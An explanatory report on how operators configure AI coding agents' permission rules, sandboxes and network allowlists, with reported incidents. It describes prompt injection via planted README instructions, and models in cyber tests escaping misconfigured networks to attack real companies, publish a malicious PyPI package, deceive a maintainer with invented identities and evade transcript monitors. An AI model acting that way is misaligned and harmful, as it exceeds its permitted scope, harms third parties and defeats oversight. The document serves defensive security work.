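# Security risks when customers misconfigure an AI agent's isolation or policy settings

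## How an AI agent's isolation and policy settings work

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to another computer. Companies use agents to write and repair software, handle office work and manage cloud systems. The company that supplies an agent (the vendor) builds in controls, and the organisation that deploys it (the operator) sets most of them. These settings form a policy that specifies which files the agent may open, which commands may run without a person's consent, and which network addresses it may contact. Software outside the model, called the enforcement layer, applies the policy by allowing, blocking or holding each action.

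A misconfiguration is a setting that the product accepts but that permits something the operator meant to forbid. It usually produces no error message. The agent keeps working, often more smoothly than before, because the control isn't blocking any of its actions.

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions reduces the subject to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate layer for each. The first is a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop for consent. The two are set separately, so an operator can switch off every approval prompt and still keep the sandbox.

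A hypothetical firm has 500 developer machines. When the automatic process that compiles and tests its software breaks, a coding agent reads the error log, changes the code and runs the tests again. The agent needs access to one repository, the company's git host (the server that stores the code and its history) and an internal package mirror (a company-run copy of the outside libraries the code uses). It must not reach production data (the live records the business runs on) or the open internet. The firm can state these requirements in two sentences, but no product accepts them in that form, so someone has to translate them into settings at several layers and get the same result on all 500 machines.

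OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own engineers, with a mandatory sandbox, a list of expected network destinations, and rules that allow routine commands. OpenAI lets requests for unfamiliar domains go to approval, while the hypothetical firm wants them refused.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a build has failed because a library is missing, and the model's next step is to install it from the mirror with `npm ci`, a command that installs a JavaScript project's libraries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces what happens in such a case. The program around the model gives it a list of messages, which includes standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model outputs text, and the program parses it for a tool's name and arguments. The program then runs the tool, adds the result to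 the list and gives the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit. The model itself never opens a file or a connection. It only proposes `npm ci`, and software that the operator has configured determines whether and how the command runs.

The agent first checks the proposed action against its permission rules, each of which allows, denies or holds for approval the actions that match a pattern. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Anthropic explains that the first match decides the outcome, so a broad deny rule blocks a command even if a narrower allow rule names it. For shell commands, Claude Code compares the pattern with the text of the command before running it, so the decision depends on how the command is written.

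If a rule holds the call, or no rule matches it, the approval settings determine whether a person, a second model acting as reviewer, or nobody has to agree. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a request passes through the operator's own scripts (hooks), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function in the operator's application. If an operator selects the bypass mode, a list of allowed commands restricts nothing, because the mode lets the call through before the allow rules are checked. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing agent, and if that reviewer crashes or returns something unreadable, the action does not run. Engineers call this failing closed, which means refusing when a control is missing, broken or unreadable.

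Once approved, `npm ci` starts as a process on the runtime, the machine or container where the agent's actions take place. If the sandbox is on, the operating system limits that process and every process it starts. Anthropic notes that the limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. This matters for `npm ci` because it can run scripts supplied by the packages it installs. Products differ in the kind of sandbox they use and in how much it encloses. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but it can read nearly the whole computer, including stored credentials. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while permission rules govern its built-in tools for reading and editing files. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, this means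 the agent can reach the same files in two ways, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

To fetch the library, the process has to send traffic out of the runtime (egress). Claude Code routes a sandboxed command's connections through a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name against an allowlist, a list of permitted hosts. It refuses any host not on the list or, in some modes, asks the user. The list starts empty, so the firm has to add its mirror. Codex uses two switches. One gives commands network access, and the other limits that access to listed destinations. An operator who turns on only the first gets unrestricted outbound connections. The library installs with either configuration, so a developer who sees only that the build now works can't tell whether outbound connections are restricted.

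File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Last, the mirror receives the request and applies its own access check to the credential sent with it. No setting in the agent product can tighten that check, so the people who run the mirror, the git host or the database have to do it. If the agent uses a developer's own login, the git host treats it as the developer and lets it open every repository that the developer can. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that a program inherits from its surroundings, whether or not the task requires it.

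| Point on the path | What it decides | Setting in Claude Code | Setting in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Whether this call is forbidden, held or allowed | `deny`, `ask` and `allow` lists | `prefix_rule` entries |
| Approval | Who has to agree | `defaultMode` | `approval_policy`, `approvals_reviewer` |
| Sandbox | Which files and processes the command can reach | `sandbox.enabled`, `sandbox.filesystem` | `sandbox_mode` |
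| Network filter | Which hosts it can contact | `allowedDomains` | `network_access`, `network_proxy` |
| Receiving system | What this credential may do | None; access rules on that system | None; access rules on that system |

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enforcement

Operators can also write instructions in plain language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where the firm could write that the agent must never contact the production database. That instruction joins the same list of messages as everything else. It makes the model less likely to propose such a connection, but if the model proposes one anyway, the enforcement layer applies its own rules, not the file. Anthropic says of such instructions that "they don't change what Claude Code allows". Pirch and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw and similar general-purpose assistants, which run on a user's own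 machine and accept third-party extensions. They say that security guidance in these assistants' instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it. In all four assistants they examined, trusted and untrusted text shared one context.

The file is still useful for giving the agent the mirror's location, which prevents many blocked attempts to find the library elsewhere. But the operator has to plan for the model ignoring the file. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and assuming that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

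Malicious instructions reach a model through prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can type the text into the agent (direct injection) or place it in a web page, email or document that the agent reads (indirect injection). Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that copies a public project whose README file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program. The build-repair agent doesn't read web pages, but it does read error logs and the documentation of outside libraries, and the firm wrote only part of that material.

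An agent can also do damage by mistake, without an attacker. Goel examines what can still go wrong when agents are "benign but fallible" and the infrastructure works as designed. In a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, he ran each scenario ten times without protections. The agent used the shell in four runs where file tools would have done the job, and in nine runs it obeyed instructions planted in repository files. When it ran untrusted commands on a machine that held secrets in its environment, it gained access to the secrets every time. None of these outcomes required a flaw in the software. However, ten runs of a deliberately exposed set-up are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

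An agent may also be reckless, pursuing a task it understands well past signs that it should stop, as Anthropic's models did in 2026 when they broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The invented firm would face a milder version if the mirror lacked a library and the agent looked for another way to reach the internet. Better instructions may make mistakes rarer but do much less against an injected command. The operator who writes the policy does not need to know which of these causes led to a given call, because the enforcement layer receives the same command in each case.

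### What an enforcement layer needs in order to hold

This problem arose long before language models, when people who did not trust one another began to share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The report required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

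Anderson applied the conditions to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that confinement, so the check was not always in force. Even if the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several attempts to penetrate the system had succeeded.

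Pirch and colleagues extend the comparison to agents. The model corresponds to the untrusted user, tools to system calls, and the program around the model to the operating system's kernel, which controls access. An operator's settings can break each of Anderson's conditions in a product that would otherwise meet it.

Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting allows exceptions to the requirement that the check always run. It lets named commands run outside the sandbox, for tools that cannot work inside it. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. Under that rule, if the firm exempts a container tool, it has to trust both the tool and every file that controls what the tool does. Anthropic warns that some of those files are in the directory where the agent can write.

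A policy can't reliably restrict an agent that can edit it. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the settings files it loads, and Codex keeps its `.codex` directory read-only. An operator who turns off file isolation in Claude Code, perhaps to stop complaints about blocked writes, also removes this protection, so one command can change the settings that apply to the next.

The policy needs verifying as well as the program that enforces it, and although settings can't make the program larger, an operator can easily make the policy too complicated to check. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses, which does not match the same request if an option comes before the address or if `https` replaces `http`. A firm that patches such gaps one pattern at a time ends up with a list of rules whose combined effect nobody can state. No current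 product can meet Anderson's size limit, because the kernels that enforce their sandboxes are much larger than GCOS III, but his conditions are still useful for checking a configuration.

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information, three of which apply directly to an agent's settings.

Fail-safe defaults means basing access on permission, so that anything nobody has thought about stays blocked. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" favors this approach because people quickly notice mistakes that block access but may miss mistakes that allow it. If a firm uses an allowlist and forgets its package mirror, builds fail and someone complains the same morning. If it uses a list of forbidden sites and forgets one, the agent can still reach that site, and nobody may notice until it causes harm.

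Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in that repository. If the command fails in the sandbox and the operator has left unsandboxed retries enabled, the rule also approves running it again outside the sandbox, although the developer may have been thinking only of the first attempt.

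Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, which limits the damage when some other control fails. The build-repair agent would get a credential for only one repository. Giving it a copy of the developer's login violates the principle, even if every rule and filter on the machine is correct.

### Misconfiguration, vulnerability and unsafe default

A product vulnerability is a flaw that allows an action the documented settings forbid, and the vendor has to fix it. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, accumulated more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws within about six months, five of them critical. An operator who chose every setting well could still have been exposed. In a misconfiguration, the software behaves as documented, and the operator has to change the setting. For example, a software update will not help a firm that turns on Codex's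 network access but forgets to set the list of allowed destinations.

An unsafe default is a vendor setting that leaves a control off or highly permissive until someone changes it. Claude Code ships with its sandbox disabled, while Codex ships with network access blocked. Whether a default is unsafe depends partly on who uses the product. Read access to the whole disk may suit a hobbyist whose machine holds little of value, but it is a poor default for 500 developers with credentials in their home directories.

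In practice, the categories overlap. If the firm turns on Claude Code's sandbox everywhere but some Linux machines lack a package the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands on those machines without a sandbox. This is called failing open, the reverse of failing closed. Anthropic documents both this behaviour and the setting that prevents it, `failIfUnavailable`. One could call the behaviour an unsafe default, because the vendor chose it, or a misconfiguration, because the firm enabled the sandbox without requiring it. A security team that found it after an incident might well report it as a vulnerability.

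Updates can also move a fault from one category to another. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, users could forbid retries outside the sandbox in their own settings, but a project's settings file could permit them again. Since that version, the project file can no longer override the user's setting. A firm that had relied on the user setting could reasonably have blamed either itself or the product, and the update closed the gap without the firm changing its configuration.

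## Deciding who sets and checks each control

Organisations other than the vendor and the operator often help determine an agent's settings. A cloud provider may supply the machine, and a contractor may build the environment on it. If nobody has written down who checks the result, each organisation can reasonably assume that another has checked it.

Cloud companies faced this problem years before agent providers did, and they divided the work between provider and customer under what is called the shared responsibility model. In Amazon Web Services' version, the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers buildings, hardware and the software that isolates customers' virtual machines from each other, while the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, user accounts and firewall rules. The division depends on the service. A company that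 rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system itself, while one that buys a managed database leaves the patching to the provider. In both cases the customer decides who may log in, and the provider won't correct a bad decision.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing agents divides the work of least privilege. Agent developers (the vendors) should limit permissions to the current task and build in checks that run before a tool is used. Deployers (the operators) should adapt those permissions to their own circumstances, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and make sure that agents don't run with excessive access to the host machine. Cloud platforms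 should provide isolated environments with restricted file and network access. For credentials, the vendor builds the system that issues them, and the operator manages them from issue to expiry, including when the underlying model changes.

The Consensus is harder to apply to isolation itself. It gives the duty to whoever controls the "product surface", which means the vendor if the product is the vendor's own, and otherwise the operator and the cloud platform together. For the hypothetical firm with 500 developer machines, this rule could assign the duty to either Anthropic or the firm. Anthropic owns Claude Code and wrote its sandbox, but ships the sandbox switched off, and only the firm can turn it on across all its machines. The Consensus's list of responsible parties (developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects) also leaves out contractors, who mattered a good deal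 in 2026. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report exploratory, and it is more useful as a starting list than as contract terms.

### Assigning the controls at one firm

A firm can settle most of this ambiguity for itself by naming, for each control, the team that sets it, a different team that checks it, and the evidence the checker keeps. For the build-repair agent the list might look like this:

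| Control | Who sets it | Who checks it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and approval mode | Platform team | Security team | Change history of the rules; effective configuration read from the machines |
| Sandbox | Platform team, using the vendor's software | Security team | Report from each machine that the sandbox started |
| Network allowlist | Network team | Security team | Dated result of an attempt to reach an address that isn't on the list |
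| Agent's credential for the git host | Git host administrators | Owner of the repository | List of repositories the credential can open |
| Access to production data | Database administrators | Security team | Access list with no entry for the agent; log of refused logins |
| Container image, if a contractor builds it | Contractor | Platform team, on delivery and after every change | Written specification and the firm's own test results |
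| Product updates | Vendor | Platform team | Version on each machine; notes on any changed default |
| Logs and alerts | Security team | Internal audit | Record of a test alert and of who answered it |

Different teams should set and check each control, because someone who misunderstood a setting when choosing it will probably misread it the same way when reviewing it. Evidence should come from the running machine wherever possible. A failed connection attempt from the container the agent uses is much stronger evidence that the network is closed than a ticket asking for it to be closed. For permission rules, the equivalent evidence is the effective configuration, meaning the settings in force on a machine after the product has combined all its configuration sources.

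The contractor's row is the easiest to leave out. The firm did not build the image, so it may not know what to test, and the contractor may not know that the agent must stay off the internet.

### How Anthropic's test networks stayed open

The best-documented failure of this kind happened at Anthropic, an AI developer with its own security staff. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, and outside firms build some of the test environments. In these capture-the-flag exercises, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and a testing firm called Irregular had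 misunderstood each other, and the machines in Irregular's environments had a working internet connection that neither company knew about.

Anthropic searched its own records for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

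That search was incomplete. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic explained that the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

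The four incidents took place in seven runs, each with a single model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of one exercise, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run it also deleted a user's account.
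- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise.
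- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

The January case involved a second fault, on Anthropic's side. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer complete the exercise and issued the command to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. Unable to stop, it looked for other ways to reach the target, then explored its surroundings and found a way out of the environment, the same one the research model used in its own run. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The way out was therefore open in January, and either stayed open or reopened for a later test, while two companies were nominally in charge of it.

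### The checks that would have caught it

Anthropic says either company could have tested every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watched the logs during the runs, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. None of these measures requires new technology. The first belongs in the network row of the firm's table, and a single attempted connection from the right machine might have been enough to reveal the problem.

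Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the trouble to relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company reviewed recent internal evaluations and found various other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox connects only to the model. Testers must also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for routes nobody intended. A monitor given the permitted scope must watch each run and end it if the agent leaves that scope.

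Another new practice is for testers to write the boundaries in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a description would then be false and the model would have no instruction to stay offline.

How much such an instruction helps depends on how recently the model read it. In September Anthropic reported replaying the Mythos 5 transcript from points close to the harmful actions and inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An agent that works for a day takes hundreds or thousands of turns, so an operator can't count on a scope rule in the opening prompt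 to stay effective.

These practices are required of organisations that test models without the usual safeguards, not of ordinary customers. The hypothetical firm could still adopt two of them with little effort, by verifying isolation before use and stating the agent's scope as a direct instruction.

### Two readings of the same incidents

In July, Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs the model through a test. The models had been given an attack to carry out and a false account of where they were, and Anthropic thought their conclusion was arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped by itself.

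By September, Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, but it now also found two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed based on what they had written.

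The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, without the history, and asked whether it pointed to a real or simulated system. The copies said 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for 1% of them. In another experiment, the researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from going ahead.

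Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the target's system forbidding access cut the model's rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was read-only. An explicit note from the people running the exercise cut the rate to zero. The research model's good conduct may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays from the same point.

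Under the September reading, the vendor bears a larger share of the responsibility. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks the task. Employees found the version without those exercises more usable, alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, and Anthropic released the more usable one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. No customer could have seen that decision in a settings file, but it affected what the model would do when a customer's settings failed.

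Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not cover the incidents. It was based only on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it removed nothing. The review therefore does not independently check the account of the incidents, which is still Anthropic's own.

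### How often newer models do the same

Seven runs are too few to show how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5 and lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

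These figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the risk in any real deployment. The automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. A low score gives little assurance about real deployments, because Opus 4.7 scored only 22% in the simulation but had attacked a real company in four runs.

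A second experiment is closer to the build-repair agent. Anthropic gave the models ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering and systems administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. These results make that harder to assume, at least for a firm that still runs an older model and whose package mirror sometimes lacks a library the build needs.

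### What each monitor would have caught

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have detected the first three incidents. None of the monitors was running at the time. Some did not exist yet, and Anthropic leaves others out of cyber evaluations because they would flag nearly everything the model does there.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
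| Cyber classifiers on released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Offline review of transcripts | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The cyber classifiers, which are models trained to recognise hacking, stopped each session almost immediately, probably because the opening instructions described an attack. A firm whose agent drifts out of scope while fixing a build would have no such instructions for the classifiers to detect. But the classifiers also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript when they saw only the actions.

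Such a firm is most likely to use auto mode as its monitor. Auto mode is an approval setting in Claude Code in which a classifier, instead of a person, reviews proposed actions before they run. It did well on two incidents and badly on the third. Anthropic suspects that this was because the third looked too much like a normal exercise and because Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block intended exercise activity. The operator's settings can also limit auto mode. The classifier doesn't review any action that an explicit allow rule covers, so every broad allow rule exempts a class of commands from review.

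Offline review, in which a model reads the transcripts after the event, missed almost all of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the reviewing model treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the reviewing model flagged about half of the actions. Operators who use one model to review another should test the reviewing model with and without the agent's reasoning.

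### A network left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month, although no one had misunderstood the network setting. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

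In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. The activity began on July 25. The institute was not monitoring the evaluation itself, but on July 28 its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

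The institute meant to leave the network open, so this was not a misconfiguration. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. It already restricted network access closely in all its other evaluations. A separate mistake, a faulty task prompt, was a true misconfiguration, and in a number of runs it led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

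The institute's network would have passed a check of only whether each setting matched its specification. The table of controls therefore also needs a date for someone to reconsider the specification, and a change of model is an obvious time to do so. The institute now requires a positive reason for granting any internet access.

Anthropic examined these transcripts separately and called Mythos 5's conduct severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated. The answer matters to operators because an improvement that depends on a model recognising a test may not carry over to real work.

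### Is misconfiguration the customer's fault?

The shared responsibility model suggests that a misconfiguration is the customer's responsibility, since the customer owns the settings. Companies make the same argument about their own staff. Amazon, for example, blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI, for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. The argument has some force, because only the customer knows that its agent must never reach production data, and no vendor can infer that from a settings file. Bengio and colleagues want deployers to face the same scrutiny as developers, because deployers control in practice what an agent can do.

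In the 2013 paper "Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations", the computer scientist Tianyin Xu and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing that developers should expect users to make mistakes and design software to handle them. Their tool, SPEX, inferred the constraints on each setting from a program's source code, such as its permitted range or its dependence on another setting. They ran it on a commercial storage system and six open-source server programs, then tested how the software reacted when a user broke a constraint. They found 743 cases in which it reacted badly, for instance by crashing or silently ignoring the user's setting, and at least 112 constraints whose design invited errors. Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the bad reactions, which is evidence against blaming the problems on user carelessness alone.

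The study covered server software that predates modern agents, and mostly settings that were wrong by the program's own standards. Some agent settings can be wrong in the same way. If the firm fills in Claude Code's list of permitted domains but leaves the sandbox off, the list does not restrict shell commands. The product could detect that combination and warn about it, and could do the same when the sandbox fails to start. SPEX would not have helped with an allowlist that contains one domain too many, because such a list is valid and is wrong only in relation to what the firm intended.

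Vendors reply that operators need flexibility. Some tools can't run inside a sandbox, some work needs the internet, and a product that blocked every risky combination would be useless to many customers. Anthropic accepts that some cyber evaluations require internet access, and the UK institute had a considered reason for granting it. This is a good argument for offering the permissive setting, but a much weaker one for making it the default or letting a control fail without alerting anyone. Still, if Claude Code refused to run wherever the sandbox was unavailable, some of the firm's developers would lose a morning's work, and a few would look for a way to turn the requirement off.

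The Anthropic incidents do not clearly support either side. The customer was the company that made the model, its supplier specialised in such tests, and nobody at either company had chosen to open the network. Better software warnings or a more careful customer might have helped, but the simplest remedy was for one named person to try the connection. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. An operator would do well to take the same attitude towards its contractors, whatever the contract says, since its own credentials and data are at stake.

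European law puts some duties on the deployer of an AI system regardless of how well the vendor designed it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or deciding on credit, so an agent that repairs software builds would usually fall outside them. They do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to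 the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

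## Choosing the isolation boundary and making sure it is on

At the hypothetical firm, the platform team configures the sandbox. It has to choose a boundary strong enough for the code that will run inside, then make sure the agent's actions run inside it. Vendors document the differences between boundaries fairly well, so choosing is the easier part. A missing boundary is hard to notice because the agent works just as well without one.

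### What each boundary shares with the host

Every sandbox shares something with the machine it runs on (the host). The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel. If code in a sandbox exploits a flaw in a kernel shared with the host, it can take over the host, no matter how carefully the operator wrote the policy.

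Operating-system sandboxes use kernel features to restrict an ordinary process. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a private view of the machine, with only the directories, processes and network connections that its configuration includes. Landlock limits which paths a process may read or write and which network ports it may use, and seccomp filters system calls. Products combine these mechanisms. For example, OpenAI uses bubblewrap and seccomp for Codex on Linux.

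These sandboxes start quickly. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a very small virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container, though Wang and Zheng built a competing sandbox. The delay adds up if every command gets a new sandbox, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. For 30 commands, Docker would add nine seconds of waiting and bubblewrap less than one. The difference almost disappears if the operator starts one container or virtual machine for the whole job.

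A container gives a program its own file system, built from an image, but still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects all of them. A container's advantage over a bare operating-system sandbox is that the developer's home directory isn't visible inside it unless someone mounts it, but someone has to maintain the image and keep its software patched.

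gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. Most system calls go to the substitute, so a malicious program has less of the real kernel to attack. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and sequential file reads that were about 20 to 40% slower. It considers this acceptable because each call to the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds anyway. That reasoning suits an agent that mostly waits for a model. The build-repair agent reads a great many source and library files whenever it runs the tests, so the firm should time a real build before choosing gVisor.

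A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides up the hardware. Its main drawback is often inconvenience. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five virtual-machine sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of whether ordinary capabilities still worked. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, but even their own product failed four tests. Developers who hit such failures every day will look for a way to work outside the sandbox.

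| Boundary | Shared with the host | Cost in speed and upkeep | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, and the host's files unless the policy hides them | Very fast; little upkeep | A developer is watching and the firm mostly trusts the code |
| Container | Kernel and any mounted directories | Slower to start; an image to maintain | Unattended work on trusted code, with the whole agent inside |
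| gVisor | A much smaller part of the kernel; mounted directories | Slower system calls; some build tools may fail | Untrusted code where virtual machines are impractical |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware and mounted directories | A whole operating system to maintain; some tools work less smoothly | Unattended work on untrusted code, or several customers' jobs on one host |

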